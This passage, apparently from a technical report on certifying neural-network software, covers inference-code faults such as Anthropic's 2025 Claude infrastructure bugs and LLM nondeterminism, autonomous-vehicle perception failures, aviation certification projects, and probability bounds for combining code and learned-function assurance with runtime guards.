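These percentages fit a total of 98, so some errors must count under several causes. The last row is the hardest to reconcile with the separation thesis. In nearly a fifth of the classifications, a reviewer could have read the whole program and found nothing wrong, because the loss of quality came from the model's sensitivity to low-precision arithmetic.

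Ekka, the tool that Gu and colleagues built, locates such errors by comparing the values inside the network with those in a trusted program. Simply measuring the difference would not work, because low-precision arithmetic makes every layer slightly different. Ekka therefore computes a ratio:

R = ‖X_T − Y_R‖ / ‖X_R − Y_R‖

X_T is a layer's output in the suspect program, X_R is that layer's output in the trusted program at the same precision, and Y_R is the trusted program's output for the layer at full precision. Suppose rounding alone moves the trusted program's output by 0.010. If the suspect program's output is off by 0.012, R is 1.2 and rounding is enough to explain the error. If it is off by 0.5, R is 50. Ekka searches for the first layer at which R rises and stays high. It identified the faulty component on the first attempt in 80% of the benchmark cases, at about $30 per case.

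This method would also suit safety-critical products, since the trained model can be the reference. But somebody has to notice an error before the method can find its cause, and noticing it can be the hardest part.

### Three faults at Anthropic

The best-documented failure of this kind in a large service affected Claude, the language model of the US company Anthropic, in August and September 2025. Users complained for weeks that its answers had become worse, although the model's weights had not changed. In *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Anthropic attributed the complaints to three overlapping infrastructure faults and denied ever lowering quality because of demand or server load.

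| Fault | Start | What went wrong | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts | Main fix on 4 September, last platform on 18 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | A misconfigured optimisation made very unlikely words likely, such as Thai characters in an English answer | 2 September |
| Compiler | 25–26 August | The program sometimes dropped the most probable next word | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

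The end dates come mainly from FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues*. Based on these dates, the routing error went undetected for at most 30 days and the corrupted output for at most eight. The effects varied between models. Willison (2025) notes that Anthropic had earlier reported problems lasting 56.5 hours for Opus 4 and 4.1.

At first, the routing error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed its traffic made the error much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had a consistently bad experience while most noticed nothing.

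The compiler fault affected Claude on Google's TPU chips, where next-word probabilities were computed in a 16-bit format but the compiler could carry out some steps in 32 bits. As a result, two steps sometimes disagreed on the most probable word, and that word was dropped from the list of candidates. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a second bug. A fast, approximate operation for finding the most probable words sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes. Whether it failed could depend on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic replaced it with an exact operation.

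A reviewer who had read only the source code could hardly have found this defect, and measuring source code coverage would not have helped. This is a strong reason to test the compiled program on the target hardware, under the conditions in which it will run. The routing error was outside the inference code, so even Level A evidence for the program that evaluates the network would not have prevented it.

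Anthropic's evaluations missed these faults for several reasons. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so benchmark scores barely changed. The faults caused different symptoms on different hardware, which made the complaints look inconsistent. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. Anthropic also admitted that it relied too much on noisy evaluations and did not immediately connect the rise in complaints on 29 August with that day's traffic change.

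A benchmark could have revealed little at the start. If 10,000 test questions had gone through the same routing, about 80 would have reached the wrong servers. Even if half of those had been answered wrongly because of the misrouting, the score would have fallen by 0.4 percentage points, well below the 1.8-point standard error of a 500-question benchmark with a typical score of 80%.

Comparing two versions question by question is more sensitive than comparing their overall scores. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) proposes a test based on the questions that only one version answers correctly. If the versions are equally good, each should get about half of these right. Suppose that out of 1,000 questions, an updated service gets 30 wrong that it used to get right, and 14 right that it used to get wrong. The overall score falls by only 1.6 points, which could easily be noise if each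 version had answered different questions. But a split at least as bad as 30 to 14 would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. Developers of safety-critical systems could use the same test after converting or quantizing a network.

Claude's quality problems returned in spring 2026 for different reasons. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes three changes to the programming tool Claude Code between March and April, including one to how much effort the model put into reasoning. The model's weights and API had no faults. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the problems had specific technical causes and that it had shipped the fixes. The product got worse although the network and its inference code were both sound, so the division into inference code and learned function doesn't cover every way a deployed network can fail.

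### One question, eighty answers

A service can also give different answers to the same question without any fault. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) recounts that in September 2025 the US company Thinking Machines Lab put one question to a language model 1,000 times, with the usual random choice of words switched off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens (words or parts of words), after which 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

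The main cause of the differing outputs is that servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how many other people are using the service. The program divides its sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding. When two words are almost equally probable, the change in rounding is enough to change which one the program outputs, and every later word then builds on a different text. Engineers had often blamed parallel processors that finish their additions in an unpredictable order. The lab rejected this explanation, in a passage that Willison quotes, because running a language model usually involves no operation with that problem.

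Szász and colleagues had to construct a network that reacted to batch size, but here an ordinary model did so on an ordinary question. The lab rewrote the relevant routines to add each request's terms in the same order in every batch, and all 1,000 answers became identical. Morph puts the overhead of such determinism at about 34%.

The 80 answers were not necessarily wrong, so this isn't a failure rate. But a test result from a quiet server may not hold on a busy one, even with identical code and weights. A car that processes one camera image at a time with fixed code avoids this source of variation.

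### Automated vehicles that ran as built

Failures of the learned function are harder to count from public records. An accident report usually describes what the software output, and a wrong output caused by the learned function looks the same as one caused by faulty inference code. To distinguish them, investigators would have to run the recorded inputs through the trained model and compare the results. None of the three public accounts below reports such a comparison. They also don't show how common perception errors are, because they were selected as examples of such errors.

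On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 investigation found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it did not detect that she was crossing the road. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed its response by one second because Uber had added a delay to avoid braking for false alarms.

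This report is the most informative of the three because it lets readers separate several causes. The unstable labels suggest a problem in the learned function, although the Safety Board didn't examine the classifier's weights. The program discarded the earlier positions and delayed its response as designed, and the delay would have passed a test against the requirement "wait one second". The Safety Board named the immediate cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road while looking at a phone, and it criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of operators. Better evidence about the inference code would not have changed any of this.

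In March 2023 a driverless taxi from the company Cruise ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco at low speed. Cruise recalled 300 vehicles and told the US road safety regulator that the software could mispredict the movement of articulated vehicles. The rear of the bus was in the taxi's view the whole time, but according to Cruise, the software was predicting the rear's motion from the expected path of the front section, which it had detected earlier. That explanation suggests a flawed model of how buses bend, but outsiders can't tell from it whether programmers wrote that model or a network learned it.

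Waymo recalled 444 vehicles in February 2024 after two collisions in Phoenix the previous December. A tow truck was pulling a pickup truck that faced backwards and sat at an angle across the lanes. A Waymo car mispredicted the pickup's path and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo blamed the unusual and persistent mismatch in direction between the two trucks. Its account establishes a prediction error but not how much of the predictor was learned. The second collision suggests that the error was systematic, since two copies of the same software failed in the same situation. A backup computer running another copy would probably have made the same error, however thoroughly its developers had verified the code.

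## Reports from certification projects

Accident reports seldom show whether a wrong output came from the code or the learned function. Certification projects are more informative because the applicant has to plan separate evidence for each. Five projects are documented well enough to compare, but only the cruise altitude project has led to a recorded agreement with an authority.

| Function | Level | Evidence for the inference code | Evidence for the learned function | Authority's position |
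|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise altitude advice | D | No details published by the company | Data, training record, tests against requirements | FAA agreed the means of compliance |
| Reading runway signs | D, then C | None for the target hardware | Tests on simulated images | None; academic study |
| Landing guidance | Worst advisory failure "major" (Level C) | Experimental program outside DO-178C | Flight tests and validation images | FAA research, not policy |
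| Alignment after touchdown | A, hypothetical | A plan for tests on the target | A structured argument | FAA research, not policy |
| Collision avoidance | None assigned | Timing on a workstation | Every grid point compared with a reference | None; research study |

### Cruise altitude advice and the first approvals

Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function suggests the best altitude to the pilot. A conventional algorithm can do this but needs a lot of computation, so Collins trained a compact network to replace it. Because the pilot can ignore the advice, the function needs only Level D assurance.

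The FAA settles novel questions like this one in an issue paper, which records the agreed solution for a particular project. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, the company began with a white paper on the network's design and operating conditions, its training data and procedure, and its test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on a means of compliance. The approved issue paper, SP06883WI-Q, applies to several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's minimum standards for types of equipment. The FAA did not relax its demands on the network just because it was a sub-component of the software.

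Kyle Ford of Collins described the project at a business aviation conference (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*). "We started small," Ford said. The function was not a new capability, and Collins worked with the FAA for over a year mainly to test the certification path.

An issue paper settles how an applicant will show compliance but doesn't approve the finished product. Neither account includes confirmation that the function is in service, the network's error rate or a description of how Collins wrote the inference code. Level D also requires little evidence about code. In the DO-178C analysis by Dmitriev and colleagues, the objectives for developing and reviewing source code don't apply at that level. The agreement is good evidence that the FAA will accept a case built on data and tests when failure has minor effects, but much weaker evidence of how the FAA would treat inference code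 at a level where reviewers have to inspect it.

In Europe, EASA has applied its *Concept Paper* to the first applications through special conditions and certification review items, which are project-specific documents much like issue papers. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025, but didn't say which functions would be approved or on what evidence.

### A runway-sign classifier at Levels D and C

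After the Level D analysis, which was a paper study, the same team built a system that finds and reads airport signs in camera images. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three versions of it. The first shows the signs to the pilot and needs Level D. The second can warn the crew or brake automatically if the aircraft is about to cross a holding position without clearance, and needs Level C. The third, for fully autonomous taxiing, would need Level A or B, and the team left it for later.

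The trained network again serves as the low-level requirements, as an executable model does in model-based development. Tests on images replace simulation. The data sets count as high-level requirements, so the team tagged each image with the written requirements it covers, such as fog, dusk or a distance of 10 to 12 metres. A reviewer could then see which conditions had too few images.

For the Level C version, the team examined 23 objectives that don't apply at Level D. It reports meeting 14 directly, mostly through reviews and tests of the networks. For four objectives about the compiled program, it tested the trained networks instead. It justified the other five by the system's design, in which two different networks run in parallel and a monitor blocks the output if they disagree.

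Those five objectives include traceability and statement coverage. The published table attributes only four of them to the two-network design. The other concerns how parts of the program exchange data and control one another. According to the table, traditional methods could meet it, but the team left that work out of scope.

The parallel design is also meant to let each network drop to Level D while the whole system stays at Level C. EASA would probably not accept this if both networks belonged to one constituent.

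The study contains almost no evidence about inference code. One network runs in MATLAB and the other in Python. The team left the source-code objectives out of its analysis because it saw no significant difference between code generated from a network and ordinary software. The study therefore assumes the separation thesis and can't count as support for it. The team suggests running the compiled program and the trained network on the same tests and comparing the results.

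### Landing guidance and the DO-178C objectives

Daedalean spent a year with the FAA studying a system that guides small aircraft to a runway from camera images. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes flight tests in Florida and works out how learning assurance fits alongside DO-178C. When the system only advises the pilot, the paper rates most failures as minor, but it rates wrong guidance without a warning as major, which corresponds to Level C.

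Balduzzi and colleagues divide requirements in a way that is close to the separation thesis. Requirements for the inference engine, the software or hardware that runs the network, specify which layers it must support, how it loads the weights and how long it may take. These requirements follow DO-178C or its hardware counterpart. Data requirements specify the network's inputs, outputs and operating conditions, and follow the W-shaped process. But Balduzzi and colleagues keep both kinds in the same item, because nobody could verify an item that had only data requirements.

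They then go through the ten groups of DO-178C objectives and list what a network adds to each.

| DO-178C objectives | Usual evidence | Addition for a network |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Plans and standards | A plan for the learning aspects, a data management plan, model standards |
| Development | Requirements, architecture, source code, compiled program | Data set requirements, training and validation data, training design, weights |
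| Checking high-level requirements | Reviews and traceability | None |
| Checking the design | Reviews and traceability | Reviews of the model design and data; coverage of the requirements by the data |
| Checking source code and integration | Code reviews, static analysis, traceability | An analysis of the network's performance |
| Testing | Tests of the compiled program on the target | An independent test set, run in training software and then on the target |
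| Checking the tests | Structural coverage, traceability | Review of the test data and its coverage of the operating conditions |
| Configuration management, quality assurance, contact with the authority | Existing processes | None |

The mapping keeps the usual evidence and adds to it. It works with whole groups of objectives, so it doesn't resolve individual ones, such as tracing low-level requirements when those requirements are weights.

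The software that flew did not follow this process. It was a C++ program on Linux, and Daedalean never intended it to meet DO-178C. It ran the networks on a graphics processor through the TVM compiler. Balduzzi and colleagues call the conversion into TVM's format fairly straightforward, apart from concerns about guarantees in the training environment. That assessment seems optimistic, given the silent errors Shen and colleagues found in TVM and similar compilers.

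Daedalean checked the converted networks by running them on the development data again and looking for significant differences. Balduzzi and colleagues argue that developers have less need to prove that conversion preserved every property if statistical guarantees apply directly to the deployed model. They also kept busy scenes from lengthening the computation. The detector can find any number of runways in constant time, and the program passes at most one to the next network.

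The learned function was also unfinished. The network made similar errors on training and validation images of familiar runways, but its performance on runways it hadn't seen needed further work, and better inference code would not have improved it.

### An argument for Level A

GE Aerospace has tried to build a safety argument for a function whose failure could be catastrophic. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) consider a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft towards the centre line after touchdown. They rely on the Overarching Properties, an alternative to DO-178C that the FAA and NASA have been considering. These require a developer to show that the specified behaviour is what people need (intent), that the product behaves as specified (correctness) and that anything extra in it does no unacceptable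 harm (innocuity).

Under "hybrid certification", ordinary components can follow existing standards while the network component follows the Overarching Properties. The inference code is part of the network component, so this division doesn't separate the code from the weights. Engineers test the network component once after training and optimisation, and again on the target or a suitable substitute.

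In Paul and colleagues' system, a separate upstream component prepares the images, so they have to assume that it treats images identically in development, qualification and flight. EASA avoids the need for this assumption by putting data preparation inside the constituent.

Requirements for the learned function are the weaker part of the argument. One example is that the training data must include every known non-adversarial variation of the input that can affect the output. An engineer can write this requirement down and trace it to a hazard, but it would be very hard to verify for camera images. Paul and colleagues leave the quality of the requirement out of scope. They use three redundant perception channels because they don't expect any network to be right every time, and they consider how to quantify a network's failure probability an open question.

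### Collision avoidance with a table of known errors

ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, chooses turns using a table of scores that engineers compute in advance. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that the table was too large for existing avionics and describes neural networks trained to imitate it. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) reports that the 45 networks total 2.4 megabytes, compared with two gigabytes for the table. *Policy Compression* describes an earlier network that performed better than the table in a simulation of 1.5 million encounters.

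Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed whole encounters instead of single advisories and found the compressed version of an early prototype unsafe, so the earlier simulations were not conclusive.

However, the table gives engineers something that camera systems lack, which is a required answer for every listed situation. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* proposed keeping part of the table beside the networks to correct them. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, have published a complete version for two simplified systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. It works as follows:

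1. Engineers train the networks on the whole table. They need no separate test set, because the networks only have to memorise a known function.
2. They run the networks on every grid point, meaning every combination of values in the table.
3. They store each point with a wrong answer, together with the right one, in a correction table.
4. In flight, the program rounds the sensor readings to the nearest grid point and looks there first. It uses a network only if the point is not in the correction table.

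| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points answered correctly by the networks | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the correction table | 1.5 MiB | 221 MiB |
| Plain array with one byte per advisory | 2.1 MiB | 35 MiB |

The last row, calculated from the number of grid points (a MiB is slightly more than a million bytes), undermines the claimed memory savings. Christensen and colleagues compare their simplified systems with the table for the full ACAS X, which needs at least 4,096 MiB but covers far more situations. A plain array for the simplified systems would return exactly the same advisories in less memory and without a network. More compact storage could reduce the climb-and-descent system to an estimated 20 MiB, but the array could also pack two advisories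 into each byte. Networks might save memory at full scale, where one part of the table could have over a billion entries, but nobody has yet shown how many of those entries a network would get wrong.

The method is a very strong way to assure a learned function, because every input that can reach a network has already been checked. Even a bad network would be acceptable, because it would only make the correction table longer. The remaining question is whether rounding to the grid is safe. Grid points are 9 degrees apart in bearing and up to 8,000 feet apart in range. Unlike the original tables, the new system doesn't interpolate between them. The 2021 work on ACAS Xu used a similar idea, after nearest-point advisories had been effective in earlier simulations.

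The correction table also depends on the inference code. It lists the errors of one implementation, and Christensen and colleagues built and timed theirs on a workstation. If an aircraft's processor rounds differently, the advisory could change at a point the table doesn't list. Engineers can prevent this by repeating the check on that processor. This is one of the few cases where developers could test the deployed model on every input it will receive. At the measured average of 46 microseconds per answer, checking all 36.5 million points takes about half an hour on the workstation, and would take two days on a processor a hundred times slower.

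### Which functions the applicants chose

These projects are consistent with the idea that separating code from learned function works best when the function is small, is advisory or has a reference for comparison, but they can't show which feature matters most. The cruise altitude function has all three, and Collins could presumably use the original algorithm as the reference to compute correct answers for as many test inputs as it wanted. The collision avoidance networks have a complete reference, but a wrong advisory could be catastrophic, so they may need an assurance level above the current limit of C. Developers have only labelled samples for runway signs and landing guidance, and their arguments needed a second network or more data on unfamiliar runways.

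The applicants also chose their own functions. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the cruise altitude function was deliberately chosen as a low-criticality trial. GE scored four candidates and gave the most weight to factors such as whether an AI implementation already existed and whether the work could be published. It gave safety criticality a weight of 1 out of a possible 9, and the maturity of existing verification evidence a weight of 0. Companies also have little reason to publish applications they abandoned. A success rate calculated from such reports would therefore be of very little use for predicting whether the next camera-based function at Level C will succeed.

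None of the five published accounts includes a finished inference program for aircraft hardware with evidence that it meets the source-code objectives of Level C or above. These projects have mostly assumed that existing methods are enough for inference code, though that may well be true.

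## How much the implementation evidence adds to a safety claim

Suppose this assumption is right, and a team can assure its inference code to Level A with existing methods. The product's safety claim is about hazardous outputs, such as a failure to brake, which either the code or the learned function can cause. Simple probability shows how much stronger that claim can become with better evidence about the code alone.

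### Adding two probabilities

Let ε be the error budget. If the trained model is right on some input by more than ε, and the deployed model's output is within ε of the trained model's, the deployed output is right too. A hazardous output therefore needs at least one of two events. Either the trained model is wrong or only just right, or the deployed model deviates by more than ε. The probability that at least one of two events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

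P(hazardous output) ≤ P(trained model wrong, or right by ε or less) + P(deviation above ε)

The bound holds whether or not the two events are independent. A late output, or one computed from data in the wrong units, counts as a deviation.

Now take an invented example. A team runs a trained braking network on 10,000 representative approaches, and it is right by more than ε every time. If its true failure probability per approach were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000, so the team can claim with 95% confidence that p is no higher than that. In general, n tests without a failure give a bound of about 3/n. The total then depends on what the team knows about deviations:

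| Evidence about deviations | Probability of deviation above ε | Upper bound on hazardous outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Anything up to 1 | 1 |
| 4,288 independent comparisons, none above ε | 7 in 10,000 | 10 in 10,000 |
| Strong (assumed) | 1 in 100,000 | 3.1 in 10,000 |
| Extremely strong (assumed) | 1 in a billion | 3.00001 in 10,000 |

Moving from the third row to the fourth makes deviations ten thousand times rarer but lowers the total by only about 3%. Testing the network on another 10,000 labelled approaches would help the team far more, because it would halve the learned function's share if the network passed them all.

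With no evidence about deviations, the 10,000 tests establish nothing certain about the product, because the trained model could be flawless while the deployed one receives every speed in the wrong units. The second row uses the number of test samples for the helicopter weight estimator, and there the implementation evidence is the weaker half. The row's total has only 90% confidence, because either of the two 95% claims could be wrong. More unlabelled comparisons would be an easy improvement.

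These figures are the lowest failure rates the team can claim, and the true rates may be much lower. If the network fails once in ten million approaches, deviations at a rate of 1 in 100,000 cause nearly all the accidents, but the team cannot tell this from its tests. When engineers can check a learned function completely, as with the collision avoidance networks and their correction table, nearly all the remaining doubt about whether the system returns the listed answers is about its code and hardware.

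### Assurance levels are not failure rates

A development assurance level does not provide the 1 in 100,000 figure. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) reproduces a chart from aviation's guidance on system development that places Level A beside a probability of one in a billion per flight hour. The severity of a failure determines both the level and the probability. The probability is a target for the aircraft function, not a measurement of how often Level A software fails.

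Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, point out that engineers usually know very little about how much a development process improves reliability on average, and generally nothing about how much it improves a particular system. Littlewood and Rushby still think that historical experience supports using software developed to the higher assurance levels where failures must be rarer than one in a billion hours. That experience is a good reason to trust the process, but it comes from conventional avionics and doesn't provide a reliability figure for a new inference program.

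Standards are unlikely to start requiring numerical estimates of software reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify it in at least one meaningful case, but that doing so won't be practical in every case. A developer who only follows a standard may therefore miss chances to reduce risk.

### How far testing can go

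An assurance level doesn't supply a failure rate, and testing would take too long to show that the rate is low enough for a life-critical system. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a system allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. On average, the first failure would take 10 billion hours to appear, or over 1.1 million years. Running ten thousand copies in parallel would shorten the average wait to 114 years.

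Repairing the program after each failure doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment in which one program's failure probability fell from 0.98 to under 0.001 per input as programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Software that runs rarely is an exception. If a program runs only once a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 1.3 years. Testing might therefore be fast enough for a network that advises on cruising altitude, but the team would need a correct answer for each of the more than 400 million situations tested in that time.

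Butler and Finelli wrote about conventional programs, but their calculation treats software as a black box, so it also applies to a learned function. Engineers can also look inside a conventional program, unlike a learned function. Littlewood and Rushby judge that testing can provide strong evidence for failure probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000 per demand, close to the figure in the invented example. The test cases must occur with the same probabilities as in service, and there must be a reliable way to judge each answer. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, also require a sound test harness and a system that doesn't accumulate state from one test to the next.

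The mix of test cases matters particularly for a learned function. Suppose a braking network fails on 1 in 100 night approaches and never by day. If 1% of the 10,000 tests are at night, the team has a 37% chance of seeing no failures. Its bound of 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate is correct for that mix. But a customer who drives at night 20% of the time should expect about 20 failures in 10,000 approaches, even if the inference code is perfect.

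Developers can also try to get below the limit by running several different versions and comparing their answers. If two versions failed independently, each once in a million inputs, they would fail together only once in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Directly establishing a very low rate of joint failures would take as much testing as establishing the same rate for a single program. The two-network runway-sign classifier may well be safer than one network, but its developers cannot simply multiply the two failure rates.

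### Code that may be perfect

For very simple systems, Littlewood and Rushby offer a way around the limits of testing. They got the idea from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody thought it plausible to claim it was free of faults. It was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and so much simpler that an assessor might reasonably believe it has no design faults.

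Littlewood and Rushby call such a system "possibly perfect". A perfect system never has a critical failure caused by a design fault, however long it runs. A system can meet its detailed specification and still not be perfect, because the specification may be wrong. Assessors express their remaining doubt as a probability of imperfection, which they can reduce with a precise specification of the critical properties, a formal proof that the software satisfies them, and tests without failures. A single failure disproves the claim of perfection, and the developer then has to replace the whole channel.

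If the complex system fails on a fraction a of demands and the simple one has a probability b of being imperfect, the probability that both fail on a demand is at most a × b. Littlewood and Rushby get this bound by pessimistically assuming that an imperfect simple system fails whenever the complex one does. They can multiply these probabilities, unlike the failure probabilities of two ordinary versions of a program, because whether the simple system is perfect is a fixed fact about its design and gives no information about whether the complex system will fail on a particular demand.

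Assessors' doubts about the two systems may still be linked, for example if both teams worked from the same mistaken requirement. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add an allowance C for common causes. If the probability is 1 in 1,000 that the complex system fails and 1 in 100 that the simple one is imperfect, multiplying them and adding a C of 1 in 100,000 gives 2 in 100,000. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, later replaced perfection with "quasi-perfection", which means the channel fails so rarely that it is perfect for practical purposes.

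The inference code and the learned function don't back each other up in this way, because the output is wrong if either one fails badly enough. Their failure probabilities therefore add. Possible perfection is still a useful idea for the deviation term. The critical property of the inference code would be that, for every permitted input, its output arrives on time and stays within ε of the trained model's output.

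Plain C code such as `dense_7` is a reasonable candidate for proof because it has fixed loops, keeps no state between calls and implements a short formula. With integer weights and a verified compiler, a developer could try to prove every step from the model description to the machine code. With floating point, the claim would have to cover the code together with a particular set of weights, because Murray's altered networks made rounding errors harmful without any change to the program. A general-purpose runtime for graphics processors is a much poorer candidate because it is complex and its developers regularly find bugs that produce wrong outputs.

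Littlewood and Rushby consider probabilities of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible. If imperfect code always deviated, even the lowest of these would raise the total in the example to 4 in 10,000. If imperfect code deviated on only 1 in 1,000 inputs, the deviation term would be 1 in 10 million, too small to matter beside the learned function's 3 in 10,000. The example's figure of one in a billion would need an even stronger argument and bring hardly any benefit. A developer who reuses the same code templates with many sets of weights could also cite the templates' history. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* examines how much the operating experience of similar earlier systems can support such claims.

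The same claim fails for most learned functions. A camera network that gives even one critically wrong answer in its final test is imperfect, and most give several. A network that gave none still could not be proved correct, because nobody can specify precisely which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. The braking neuron is an exception because it has an exact specification, and simple algebra proves that the good weights meet it.

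### A simple guard beside the network

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) write in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that engineers can assure traditional software because "we know exactly how it works". By contrast, they would treat learned components as untrusted black boxes and check their outputs while the system runs, preferably with highly assured conventional software.

Suppose the car has a separate radar and a short program that brakes when less than two seconds remain. Assessors accept the 3.1 in 10,000 for the network and its code together, believe the guard has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, and allow 1 in 100,000 for common causes. The probability that neither brakes in time is then at most

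0.00001 + 0.00031 × 0.01 = 0.0000131

or 1.3 in 100,000, about 24 times lower than without the guard. Reducing the network's deviation rate to one in a billion would hardly change this result. A guard that assessors only fairly confidently believe to be perfect therefore does much more for the claim than a ten-thousandfold improvement in the inference code.

The guard can also brake when it shouldn't, which Littlewood and Rushby count as a separate risk. The multiplication is valid only if the network's software cannot disable the guard, for example by overwriting its memory or taking all its processor time. Implementation evidence is valuable here because it can show that the two programs are properly separated.

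A simple guard isn't always available. A program that checks whether a camera network has missed a pedestrian must itself find pedestrians, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that it may need machine learning too. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) also assesses run-time checks and recommends further research into real-time monitoring along with new standards.

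Redundancy can make evidence about the inference code more important. In the runway-alignment design by Paul and colleagues, three cameras feed three networks, and the flight management system announces a failure when all three results disagree for ten cycles in a row. If all three networks run on the same faulty program, they could produce the same wrong answer, and the system would not announce a failure. The extra cameras may reduce some errors of the learned function, but they don't make a shared coding error less likely.

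### Intent, correctness and innocuity

The Overarching Properties that Paul and colleagues use for their safety argument help to show which claims implementation evidence can support and which it can't:

| Property | What evidence about the inference code can show | What remains for the learned function |
|---|---|---|
| Intent (the right specification) | Almost nothing | That the requirements and training data match what people need |
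| Correctness (built as specified) | That the deployed model agrees with the trained one and answers on time | That the trained model meets its requirements |
| Innocuity (no harmful extras) | That the program has no stray branches or unwanted side effects | That the weights contain no harmful behaviour nobody asked for |

The requirement "Brake when less than one second remains" would be a failure of intent even if the code implemented it perfectly. Correctness divides in the same way as the additive bound. Paul and colleagues require the tests after training and the tests on the target to run on the same qualification data, which the developers must not have used. They believe that these tests, together with the other premises of their argument, are enough to reveal any shortcomings, but they haven't tried this on a finished system.

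A Level A claim would need much more evidence than the published data for their example provide. The test set has 26,396 images from a flight simulator. If the images were independent and the network passed on every one, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be about 1 in 8,800 images, which is far above the target for a catastrophic failure. The network is also much less accurate at night, with a mean squared error four to six times as large as in the other conditions. The inference code could reproduce these errors exactly and still meet its share of the correctness requirement.

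Ordinary software evidence is most useful for showing innocuity, because coverage reports and code reviews can expose branches that serve no requirement. Engineers can't inspect the parts of a network this way, so Paul and colleagues require them to list every way the network component could contribute to an unacceptable effect and address each one with a requirement on that component or a later one. They concede that proving the list complete is hard.

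### Testing the deployed model as a black box

A team could avoid the additive bound by testing the deployed model on its target hardware. If the model gets 10,000 representative approaches right on that hardware, the bound of 3 in 10,000 applies to code and weights together, with no separate deviation term.

Durand and colleagues, two of whom work for the autonomous aviation company Xwing, favour much of this approach. They treat the network as a black box, because architectures change too quickly for authorities to certify each one, and have the applicant estimate the failure probability over all intended operating conditions. Their illustrative target for failing to detect a runway is 1 in 10,000 per approach. Demonstrating this would take about 30,000 approaches without a failure. To reduce the number of tests, they propose a statistical method that concentrates on informative conditions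 and fits a simpler model to the results. The simpler model could easily miss an isolated fault, such as the stray branch at 30 metres.

If the team tests the product directly, it doesn't have to derive an error budget, prove a limit on rounding or explain every difference between the training framework and the target. A test with the real sensors and interfaces also covers data preparation. For a Level C function with a modest numerical target, direct testing is probably the most convincing single piece of evidence.

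Rare random faults don't invalidate the result. If a timing fault occurs in 1 of 100,000 approaches, 10,000 tests will probably miss it, but the bound of 3 in 10,000 already allows for failures that rare. The real danger comes from faults that depend on conditions absent from the test:

- **Memory corruption.** Suppose a counter overflows after 50 hours of continuous running and flips the sign of the braking neuron's first weight. The weight becomes −0.5 and the car never brakes again. If each test restarts the program and lasts five minutes, the team collects over 800 hours of testing without ever reaching the fault.
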